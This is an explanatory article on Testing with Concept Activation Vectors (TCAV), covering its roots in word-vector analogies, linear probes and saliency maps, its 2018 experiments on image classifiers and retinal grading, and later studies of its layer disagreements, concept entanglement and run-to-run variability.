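# Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and the idea that concepts are directions in a neural network

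## What was known about directions in neural networks before 2018

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is a method for measuring how much a neural network's predictions depend on a concept that a person can define with examples. The usual example is testing whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes. Been Kim led the work at Google. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues first described the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which was published in its final form in 2018. TCAV treats a concept as a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. A general version of that idea, the linear representation hypothesis, now underlies much research on language models.

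The idea that concepts are directions in a neural network was already several years old by 2018. Kim's group took it from work on word vectors and image classifiers, some of which supports it better than the rest, and combined it with derivatives, which other explanation methods already used.

### Activations, gradients and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons (also called units), and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers produced by the previous layer. A layer's activations for one input form a list called an activation vector. The numbers in this list can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a layer of two neurons gives points on a sheet of paper. Real layers are far larger. The early layers of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, produce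 a few million numbers per picture.

The classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The network computes the zebra logit from the activations at a chosen layer by a fixed calculation, so the logit is a function h of that layer's activation vector **a**. The gradient of h, written ∇h(**a**), lists how fast the logit rises as each neuron's activation rises and the others stay fixed. If a layer has two neurons and the logit is 2a₁ + a₂, the gradient is (2, 1). In a real network h is not linear, so the gradient differs from one input to the next and describes only the effect of small changes in the activations.

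Often one wants to know what happens when several neurons change together, in fixed proportions. Such a combination is a direction, a vector **v** of length 1, and the rate at which the logit changes along it is the directional derivative:

lim (ε→0) [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**) · **v**

The right-hand side is a dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. If the gradient is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the logit by 0.2.

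A linear classifier can find a direction that stands for something, such as stripes. It multiplies each coordinate of a point by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose we use the two-neuron layer again and plot a hundred photographs as dots on the sheet, with the striped ones in a cloud towards the upper right and the others in a cloud towards the lower left. Training the classifier means finding a straight line that separates the clouds. The arrow at right angles to this line, pointing into the striped side, is called the normal, and its coordinates are the classifier's weights. If the normal is (0.6, 0.8), a particular mixture of the two neurons stands for stripes, rather than either neuron alone. With more neurons, the line becomes a flat surface of higher dimension (a hyperplane), which also has a normal.

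### Word vectors

The most famous evidence that directions carry meaning came from word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, a list of often a few hundred numbers, that a model learns for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers drew wide attention to arithmetic on these vectors. In their best-known example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives a geographical example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", that step is a direction for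 gender.

However, the researchers had designed their models to preserve linear regularities of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence about networks built without that goal.

It also turned out to depend heavily on which words one tries. The standard benchmark, the Google analogy test, covered nine grammatical and five semantic categories, and two of the semantic ones, with more than half of the semantic questions between them, both paired capitals with countries. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test called BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They trained their own vectors with GloVe, then the best-performing method on the Google test. These vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. (A recent survey, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026),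 in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives the fall as 75% to below 30%, with an earlier published figure for the first number.)

The average combines very different results for different relations. In another model that Gladkova and colleagues built, from counts of which words occur together, accuracy was 79% for countries and capitals but only 25% for male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", the relation in the famous example. For animals and their shelters (fox, den) it was zero. The scoring was also lenient, because the search for the nearest word skipped the three words in the question. A calculation that landed closest to "king" could therefore still count as a success for "queen".

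*Analogies Explained* (2019) later gave a theoretical explanation for this unevenness. It shows that the gap between the computed vector and the vector for "queen" is a sum of error terms, which depend on how the words involved co-occur in text. Only some relations therefore come close to being directions in a given set of embeddings.

### Single neurons or mixtures of them

Researchers who studied image classifiers had mostly looked for meaning in individual neurons, by collecting the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and seeing what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions, collecting the pictures whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with a random vector. In networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the pictures for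 a random direction shared visible traits, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit, and looked about as coherent as the pictures for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the activation space as a whole, more than the individual neurons, holds the semantic information.

That was a judgement by eye, and people are good at finding a theme in ten pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a measurement instead. It assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appeared, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For every neuron, it compared the image regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions marked for each concept. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two regions was more than 4% of their combined area,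 which is a low threshold.

They then randomly rotated the activation space of one AlexNet layer, so that each of its 256 new axes was a random mixture of the original neurons. A rotation loses no information, and a later layer can undo it exactly, so the rotated network classifies just as well. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. By this measure, random directions match far fewer recognisable concepts than neurons do.

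This counts against the stronger reading of the 2013 result, but directions chosen for a particular concept may still be meaningful. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of later work, similarly states that a network may represent features as linear combinations of neurons even when its design favours single neurons as carriers of meaning. Kim and colleagues went further and cited *Network Dissection* as showing that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions. That is a generous reading, since *Network Dissection* assigns its concept labels to individual neurons.

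### Linear probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave better support for learned directions. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activation vectors of one layer of a network, either finished or still in training, to find out what they can read from that layer. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

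They fitted probes to predict the same classes as the network. In ResNet-50, a deep classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 88% after the third block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes separable by a flat boundary.

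This is consistent with information theory, according to which a later layer can never contain more information about the picture than an earlier one. Successive layers discard information but rearrange what is left into a form that a simple classifier can read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw code contains everything the picture does, but a person reading the code could not recognize the lion in time to escape.

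Researchers can also train a probe to predict a property other than the network's own classes, if they have labelled examples of it. If the probe succeeds, its normal vector is a direction for that property in that layer.

### Saliency maps

In these years, researchers usually explained an image classifier's decision with a saliency map rather than directions. A saliency map shades each pixel by its importance for the result. In the simplest version, the shade is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that pixel, so a small change to a bright pixel would alter the logit substantially. Many refinements followed, mostly to make the maps less noisy. For instance, Guided Backprop produces crisper maps by discarding negative values as it propagates the gradient back through the network.

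Kim and colleagues made two complaints about such maps. First, a map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how the network treats cats in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Second, the user cannot choose what the map is about. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, for example, the maps still don't give a number for how important ears are to the prediction "cat".

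Kim's group also tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied more on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at the maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

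*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a parallel project that Kim co-wrote, raised a more basic doubt about whether saliency maps explain what a network has learned. The team replaced the learned weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change substantially. Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Kim's group summarised the finding as a weakness of saliency maps generally, which overstates it, because plain gradient maps did change and passed the test. Some other methods had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after much of the network was random, although the pattern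 of positive and negative values had scrambled almost at once.

Even the verdict on Guided Backprop is open to dispute. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that most ImageNet pictures show one centred object, which a reasonable map might highlight for both a trained and a random network. When they placed two pictures side by side, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided Backprop highlighted that picture for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. They object to the choice of test images but accept that an explanation must depend on the model it explains. Researchers still run the randomization check on new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

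### Decodable and used

A saliency map is computed from the gradient of a logit, so when the method is sound, it measures how the output depends on individual pixels, but not on concepts. A probe can test for any concept that someone can label, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that concept. Alain and Bengio claimed only that a probe tests whether information about some factor is "present" in a layer.

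A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. Lee and colleagues describe a similar split in later research, between measuring a concept with a probe and changing it by adding a vector to the activations. A concept can be highly decodable without being used, even in a network that has learned nothing about it. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained digit classifier, the error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% on the network's random features.

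The two-neuron layer shows how the same thing can happen in a trained network. Stripes lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a probe separates striped photographs from the rest without error. If the zebra logit is 2a₁ + a₂, moving an activation vector in the striped direction raises the logit by 2 for each unit moved. If the logit is instead 4a₁ − 3a₂, the gradient is (4, −3), and its dot product with the striped direction is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. More stripes would then not change the zebra score, even though the probe would be just as accurate.

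## The 2018 method and its experiments

TCAV combines a linear probe with a directional derivative along the direction the probe finds. Kim and colleagues described this as a translation between two vector spaces. The network's state is a point in a space E_m, whose axes stand for quantities such as pixel values and neural activations. People think in another space, E_h, whose axes stand for an unknown set of concepts such as "curly" or "striped". An interpretation of the network is a function g from E_m to E_h, and if g is linear, they call it a linear interpretability. They expected any such map to be imperfect, since it may fail to explain parts of E_m and cannot cover every concept people have.

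The user chooses one concept and one layer, and TCAV looks for one direction rather than constructing the whole map. The method assumes that this concept corresponds roughly to a direction in that layer, but not that other concepts do. This is a much narrower assumption than the linear representation hypothesis.

### From examples to a direction

The user first collects concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and random examples, such as photographs of anything. The concept examples need not come from the network's training data, and the network need not have a label for the concept. Some of the 2018 experiments used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine. The user also picks a layer, and the network computes that layer's activation vector for each picture.

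A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two sets of activation vectors. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the normal to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept examples. Martin reran the method on Inception v3 in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), and reports that the released code trains a linear support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between the two sets. Other procedures give somewhat different directions, and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that the choice of procedure can change the final score.

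In the eleven layers of Inception v3 that Martin studied, an activation vector has between 81,920 and 352,800 entries. With so many dimensions and only a hundred or so pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two sets, even two random ones, so finding a CAV doesn't show that the network represents the concept.

The classifier's accuracy on pictures outside its training set is more informative. When Martin trained classifiers to tell one random set of pictures from another, they learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy for real concepts at different layers. It was high throughout the network for colours, but rose in the later layers for objects and people. However, high accuracy shows only that a concept can be decoded from a layer's activations.

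### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

To find out whether the network uses the concept, TCAV takes inputs from the class of interest, such as zebra photographs. The conceptual sensitivity of class k for one input x is the directional derivative of the class's logit along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · **v**

Here f(x) is the activation vector in the chosen layer, hₖ computes the logit for class k from it, and **v** is the CAV. Conceptual sensitivity is a single number for each picture and concept, whereas a saliency map has a number for every pixel.

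The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which this number is positive:

TCAV score = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

Xₖ is the set of inputs with label k, and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

Suppose the CAV for stripes in the two-neuron layer is (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra logit has the following gradients for five zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
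|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.35) | 0.3 − 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0 + 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | (0.4, −0.28) | 0.24 − 0.224 | 0.016 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The last photograph's sensitivity of 0.016 counts as much as the fourth's 1.6, although it is a hundred times smaller. If the two tiny values are noise, the network responds clearly to stripes in only two of the five zebra photographs, but the score is still 0.8.

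Kim and colleagues counted the signs of the sensitivities because the result is easy to read, but they noted that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the size. Martin found a case where the choice matters. In the last of the eleven layers, pictures of pure noise got the same TCAV score for stripes as zebra photographs did, although their sensitivities were distributed very differently. A CAV for dots also gave zebras the same score as a CAV for stripes. Counting only sensitivities above 0.05 removed nearly all the noise in this example and kept the signal.

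A score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0.5 a neutral one, and a score near 0 a mostly negative one, as *α-TCAV* (2026) explains. A score of 0 means that the sensitivity was not positive for any of the class's photographs. This would also happen if the concept strongly lowered the class logit, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the concept is unimportant. Martin read it that way after making a CAV for a "banded" texture. The CAV was good at sorting zebra photographs by how banded they looked, but its TCAV score for the zebra class was 0, and Martin concluded that the concept hardly mattered to the prediction.

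If the calculation from a layer to the logit is linear, the gradient at that layer is the same for every input. All inputs then have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so its score is exactly 0 or 1. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) left out the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 for this reason.

### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, and any CAV yields a score. The score can depend heavily on which random examples the user picked. In the five-photograph example, turning the CAV by less than four degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.55, 0.84), makes both tiny sensitivities negative and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4.

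Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the mean score and 0.5 with the scatter of the scores:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. If t is large enough in either direction, they treat the concept as related to the class. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. They discard CAVs that fail this test.

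The comparison value of 0.5 follows from symmetry. When both sets of pictures are random, swapping them reverses the CAV, which flips the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Both orders are equally likely, so these CAVs score 0.5 on average, though a single one may score far from it.

With 500 runs, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5 and easily passes the test. The test also doesn't cover every source of chance, because only the random examples change from run to run. A different set of striped pictures might give a different result.

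Later users have mostly used fewer runs. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, whose mean score is often very close to 0.5. *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses 30. The usage example in the code that Kim and colleagues released sets the number of random experiments to 2. Later research, including *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), examines how much the results vary with the random examples.

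### Relative CAVs

The CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. A classifier that separates striped textures from random photographs may mostly learn to detect a regular pattern that fills the frame, and dotted and meshed textures have such patterns too.

Kim and colleagues separate such concepts by replacing the random examples with examples of the alternative concept. Training the classifier on concept C against concept D gives a relative CAV, and the dot product of a picture's activation vector with this CAV indicates whether the picture is closer to C or D. For three textures, they train a classifier on stripes against dots and mesh combined, then do the same for dots and for mesh. They use relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease.

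A relative score has a narrower meaning than an ordinary one. If stripes score 0.9 against dots for the zebra class, then moving from dotted towards striped raises the zebra logit in nine out of ten photographs. That could happen because stripes raise the logit, or because dots lower it and stripes have no effect. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

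### Experiments on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs match the concepts they are named after. They sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation vector and a CAV, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV showed women wearing neckties. They also used DeepDream, which changes a picture step by step to strengthen a chosen activation, and obtained recognisable patterns for knitted textures, corgis and huskies. These checks are encouraging, but they rely on the viewer's judgement. Martin, who repeated both checks, warned that people who expect to see stripes are easily persuaded that they see them.

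In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues tested all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception v3, both trained on ImageNet. Many results agreed with common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In one GoogLeNet layer, the "dotted" concept also had a high score for zebras, but those CAVs failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes always had the highest score for zebras.

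To test which concepts mattered to a network's dumbbell class, Kim et al. collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. "Arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tested. This result quantified an association that Google researchers had noticed earlier, when they used DeepDream to draw a dumbbell and got one with an arm attached.

The networks were also sensitive to gender and race, although they weren't trained with labels for either. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", a correlation other researchers had already noticed. The influence of race grew in layers closer to the output, while the influence of texture on the zebra class appeared in earlier layers.

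There is no independent record of what the network was doing for any of these results. The results for zebras and fire engines show that the method can recover what everyone expects. The result for aprons is more useful if it is right, but it is harder to interpret. The score shows that moving activations along the "female" CAV tends to raise the apron logit, but the CAV may not represent gender alone, since pictures of women may also differ from the comparison pictures in clothing or setting. Nicolson and colleagues call this problem entanglement.

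Martin's rerun adds some evidence linking stripes to zebras. In one run, in a late layer of Inception v3, 146 of 150 zebra photographs had positive sensitivity to the striped CAV, though scores in that layer varied widely with the choice of random examples. Martin also tested larger steps along the CAV than a derivative covers. He added increasing amounts of the striped CAV to the activations of 50 horse photographs and let the network finish its calculation. The probability of "zebra" rose at different rates for different photographs until the network classified them as zebras, which is direct evidence that the direction affects the output. But the same procedure with a CAV for "sky" eventually made the network classify every picture as an "ear", so a large step along a CAV can also produce a meaningless result.

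In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. They got the network to classify noise images and slightly altered photographs of other things as zebras. The TCAV scores for stripes were distributed differently for these images than for real photographs of zebras. Kim and colleagues suggested that such a difference could trigger an alert, but did not present it as a sufficient defence.

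### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on the captioned pictures whose saliency maps online workers had failed to understand. They used three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and wrote a word at the bottom of each picture. In one version of the data, the word always named the class. In the others, they replaced it with a random word, such as "rabbit", with a fixed probability. They trained four networks, each at a different level of this noise. A network could classify the pictures from the captions alone if there was no noise, but at 100% noise the captions were useless.

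The researchers used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as the ground truth for how much it relied on the image. To compute the TCAV scores, they made an image CAV from each class's pictures and a caption CAV from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

The TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, this accuracy was high and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept at every noise level. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the image concept's score rose as the noise increased. This is the strongest evidence in the 2018 work that a TCAV score tracks what a network uses, because accuracy is measured from the network's behaviour without any CAV.

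Kim and colleagues rightly call this ground truth "approximated". High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the image alone, but a network that has learned both cues might still rely mainly on the caption when there is one. A drop in accuracy could mean that the network relied on the caption, but it could also occur because images without captions are unlike any in the training data.

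The study with 50 workers used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of saliency map. Each worker judged a single network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and kind of map. Each task showed four pictures with their maps. The overall result was close to chance. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the more important concept, the other kind did not, so a user who did not already know the answer could not tell which map to trust.

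The workers rated only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with TCAV scores, which no workers saw. The study is therefore evidence against two kinds of saliency map, but it does not show that people understand TCAV better. Two scores are probably easier to compare than two sets of maps, but people could also misread the scores, for instance by taking a score of 0.8 to mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction.

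### Diabetic retinopathy

The last experiment used a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

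At level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level scored high, and a sign with no diagnostic value scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, a sign more typical of level 2. Kim and colleagues saw HMA's high score as consistent with the model's errors, since it often graded level 1 photographs as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

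The experiment shows how a TCAV score can help an expert notice a specific fault, in terms the expert already uses, but the score does not fully explain the error. A high TCAV score for HMA at level 1 means that more HMA tends to raise the level 1 logit on level 1 photographs. That effect alone would push the model towards the correct grade. To explain why the model predicted level 2 instead, an analysis would have to show that HMA raises the level 2 logit even more on the same photographs.

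## Tests of the method's reliability, 2020 to 2026

In 2018 Kim and colleagues could compare TCAV with a network's known behaviour only in the caption experiment. Later researchers built more cases where the behaviour was known, and repeated the same analysis many times to see how much the scores varied. Their results raise doubts about whether a CAV represents the concept it is named after and whether rerunning the analysis would give the same score.

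### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues made a set of synthetic images called Elements, each containing several shapes whose colour, texture and position they controlled. If a class consists of images with a striped triangle, an accurate network must respond to stripes and triangles, which gives a known answer to compare the TCAV scores with. They ran similar tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

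They first asked whether CAVs for one concept in two layers have the same meaning. Let f be the calculation that turns the earlier layer's activation vector **a** into the later layer's. The two CAVs are consistent if, for every input,

f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂

A step along the first CAV must then change the later layer exactly as a step along the second does. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period **v**₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. For stripes in ResNet-50, even a **v**₂ that they optimised to satisfy the condition did not do so, though ordinary striped CAVs came closer than random ones.

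This condition is stricter than TCAV needs, because two CAVs give the same score whenever their sensitivities have the same signs. Comparing the scores is therefore a better test. For each pair of a concept and a class, the layers whose score was above the average for random CAVs were counted, and the count was converted to a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all layers on one side). The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ImageNet, so on average more than nine in ten layers were on the majority side. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet had values of 0.5 or below, so at least a quarter of their layers were on the opposite side from the rest.

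TCAV scores can differ between layers even when the concept classifiers are accurate. In the Elements dataset, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the score in one layer suggested that crosses raise the class's logit, and the score in the next layer suggested that they lower it. In ResNet-50, a late layer linked stripes to tigers and leopards, but earlier layers did not.

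Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, in which case conflicting scores from two layers can both be right. They recommend making CAVs for several layers, which exposes disagreements, but users must still decide what to conclude from them.

*E-TCAV* offers a partial answer for the last layers of the network. It computes CAVs as a difference of means (the average activation vector of the concept examples minus that of the random examples) and measures agreement as 1 minus the distance between two layers' scores. Agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before it and declined further back. The paper therefore recommends using the penultimate layer's score for all of the last five layers. The logit is usually a linear function of the penultimate layer, so its gradient is the same for every photograph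 and one dot product is enough to compute the score. But when the logit is linear, the score can only be 0 or 1. An earlier layer's score of 0.75 might therefore be replaced by 1, and the user would no longer see that the concept's influence was mixed across photographs.

### What a CAV responds to besides its concept

A user names a CAV after its concept examples, but the classifier uses whatever separates those examples from the random ones. Suppose the first neuron in the two-neuron layer responds to triangles, the second responds to red, and the class logit is a₁. The logit's gradient is (1, 0), so red has no effect on it. If most of the red examples happened to be triangles, the CAV for red might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity would then be 0.6 for every image, so red would get a TCAV score of 1.

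Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of Elements to study such entanglement. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. When every red shape was a triangle but triangles could also have other colours, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles only occurred together, the CAVs were almost the same. Colours that exclude each other often had CAVs pointing in partly opposite directions, so a CAV for red also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

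Nicolson and colleagues then computed scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high in several layers, but in the second, red did too. They consider the score for red misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle.

The experiment shows that CAVs become entangled when concepts occur together, but it does not show that the high score for red is wrong. Every red shape in the second version is a triangle, so a network could raise the logit for striped triangles in response to red as well as to a triangular outline and still make no mistakes. Its perfect accuracy shows that it can do without red, but TCAV measures whether red raises the logit. Testing the network on red striped squares, which this version does not contain, would help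 to settle the matter. If the network classified them as striped triangles, the high score for red would be correct.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Activations in a convolutional layer roughly preserve the image's layout, so a classifier trained on pictures with stripes on the left learns a CAV for stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues detect this dependence by measuring the length of the part of the CAV that corresponds to each position. They also used such CAVs to test a network on the class "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs, which indicates that the network had learned to use the position of the stripes.

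The contrast images can matter as much as the concept examples. Nicolson and colleagues showed this in a follow-up to other researchers' use of CAVs for skin cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random pictures as the contrast, the classifiers used to make the CAVs were 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Accuracy was 80–90% for simple artefacts such as rulers and dark corners.

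But with the better contrast images, CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Both may have only separated images with visible vessels from images without them. A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular vessels, would target the difference directly. The similarity between the two vessel CAVs was only 0.11, where 1 means identical, so the low accuracy is the stronger reason for doubt. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

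Many of the scores had agreed across layers and hardly changed with the contrast images, and the irregular signs had scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. A user who checked only statistical significance and plausibility would probably have accepted them. Nicolson and colleagues still think CAVs are worth using, but advise users to check their accuracy, compare the CAVs of related concepts and examine how the CAVs depend on position.

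*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations of the same model also varied greatly with the dataset used for the concept examples. The concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises zebras more easily than stripes, stripes are a doubtful explanation of how it recognises zebras. The paper recommends using only concepts that are easy to learn, which would probably exclude the melanoma signs. It also recommends using no more than 32 concepts, because people found longer explanations much less useful.

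### Scoring correlated concepts together

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) attribute many false results to testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, needs pictures labelled for many concepts and for the class. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the class. If two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variation to the one with the stronger association. It also reports how much variation remains unexplained.

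One test used a skin cancer classifier trained on images without a microscope lens artefact. The artefact was then added to more and more of the melanoma images used for the audit. ICON always attributed less than 1% of the total importance to the artefact in the last two layers. The importance based on TCAV scores stayed high, although the network could not have learned the artefact as a sign of melanoma.

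This comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. Rane and colleagues describe CAV methods as measuring whether a concept is decodable, but a TCAV score also depends on the logit's gradient. To compare the methods, they used the score's distance from 0.5 as the concept's importance, so a concept counts as maximally important if the sensitivity has the same sign in every picture, even if it is tiny. And an artefact that a network never saw in training can still change its output.

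ICON has the opposite weakness, because in a hidden layer it measures what the activations contain, not what the logit depends on. Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with other tests, and they ran a convincing one themselves. ICON suggested that a network detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to guessing.

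### Why the score changes from run to run

A CAV changes with the random examples, even when the concept examples stay the same. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a CAV for tails to retrieve cat pictures with VGG16, another image classifier. Across 50 random seeds, the share of cat pictures they found ranged from 18% to 86%. Moving the two sets of activations further apart and averaging ten classifiers narrowed the range to 62% to 90%. But they describe their random examples as random vectors rather than photographs, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary use.

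Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau worked out the mathematics in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They keep the concept examples fixed and let N, the number of random examples, grow. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they assume that the classifier's weight vector **v**_N approaches some limit **v**_∞. They then prove that the remaining error, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution:

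√N (**v**_N − **v**_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

The variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples give a tenth of the variance. The sensitivity for one photograph is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient, so its variance falls at the same rate. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for other ways of computing a CAV, and their experiments on images, text and tables showed the same pattern.

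The variance of the TCAV score did not follow it. In most of their experiments it stayed roughly constant as N grew. The five zebra photographs, whose score fell by half after a small turn of the CAV, show why. With a turn of 7 degrees, to (0.5, 0.866), their sensitivities change as follows:

| Photograph | Sensitivity with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with (0.5, 0.866) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
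| 2 | 0.02 | −0.053 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.016 | −0.042 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

No sensitivity changes by more than about 0.13, but two of them change sign. Photographs 2 and 5 have gradients in the same direction, and the CAV at right angles to both is about (0.57, 0.82). Suppose the CAV approaches this limit as random examples are added. With a hundred times as many, its typical error is ten times smaller, but it still falls on one side of the limit or the other, so the score continues to jump between 0.8 and 0.4.

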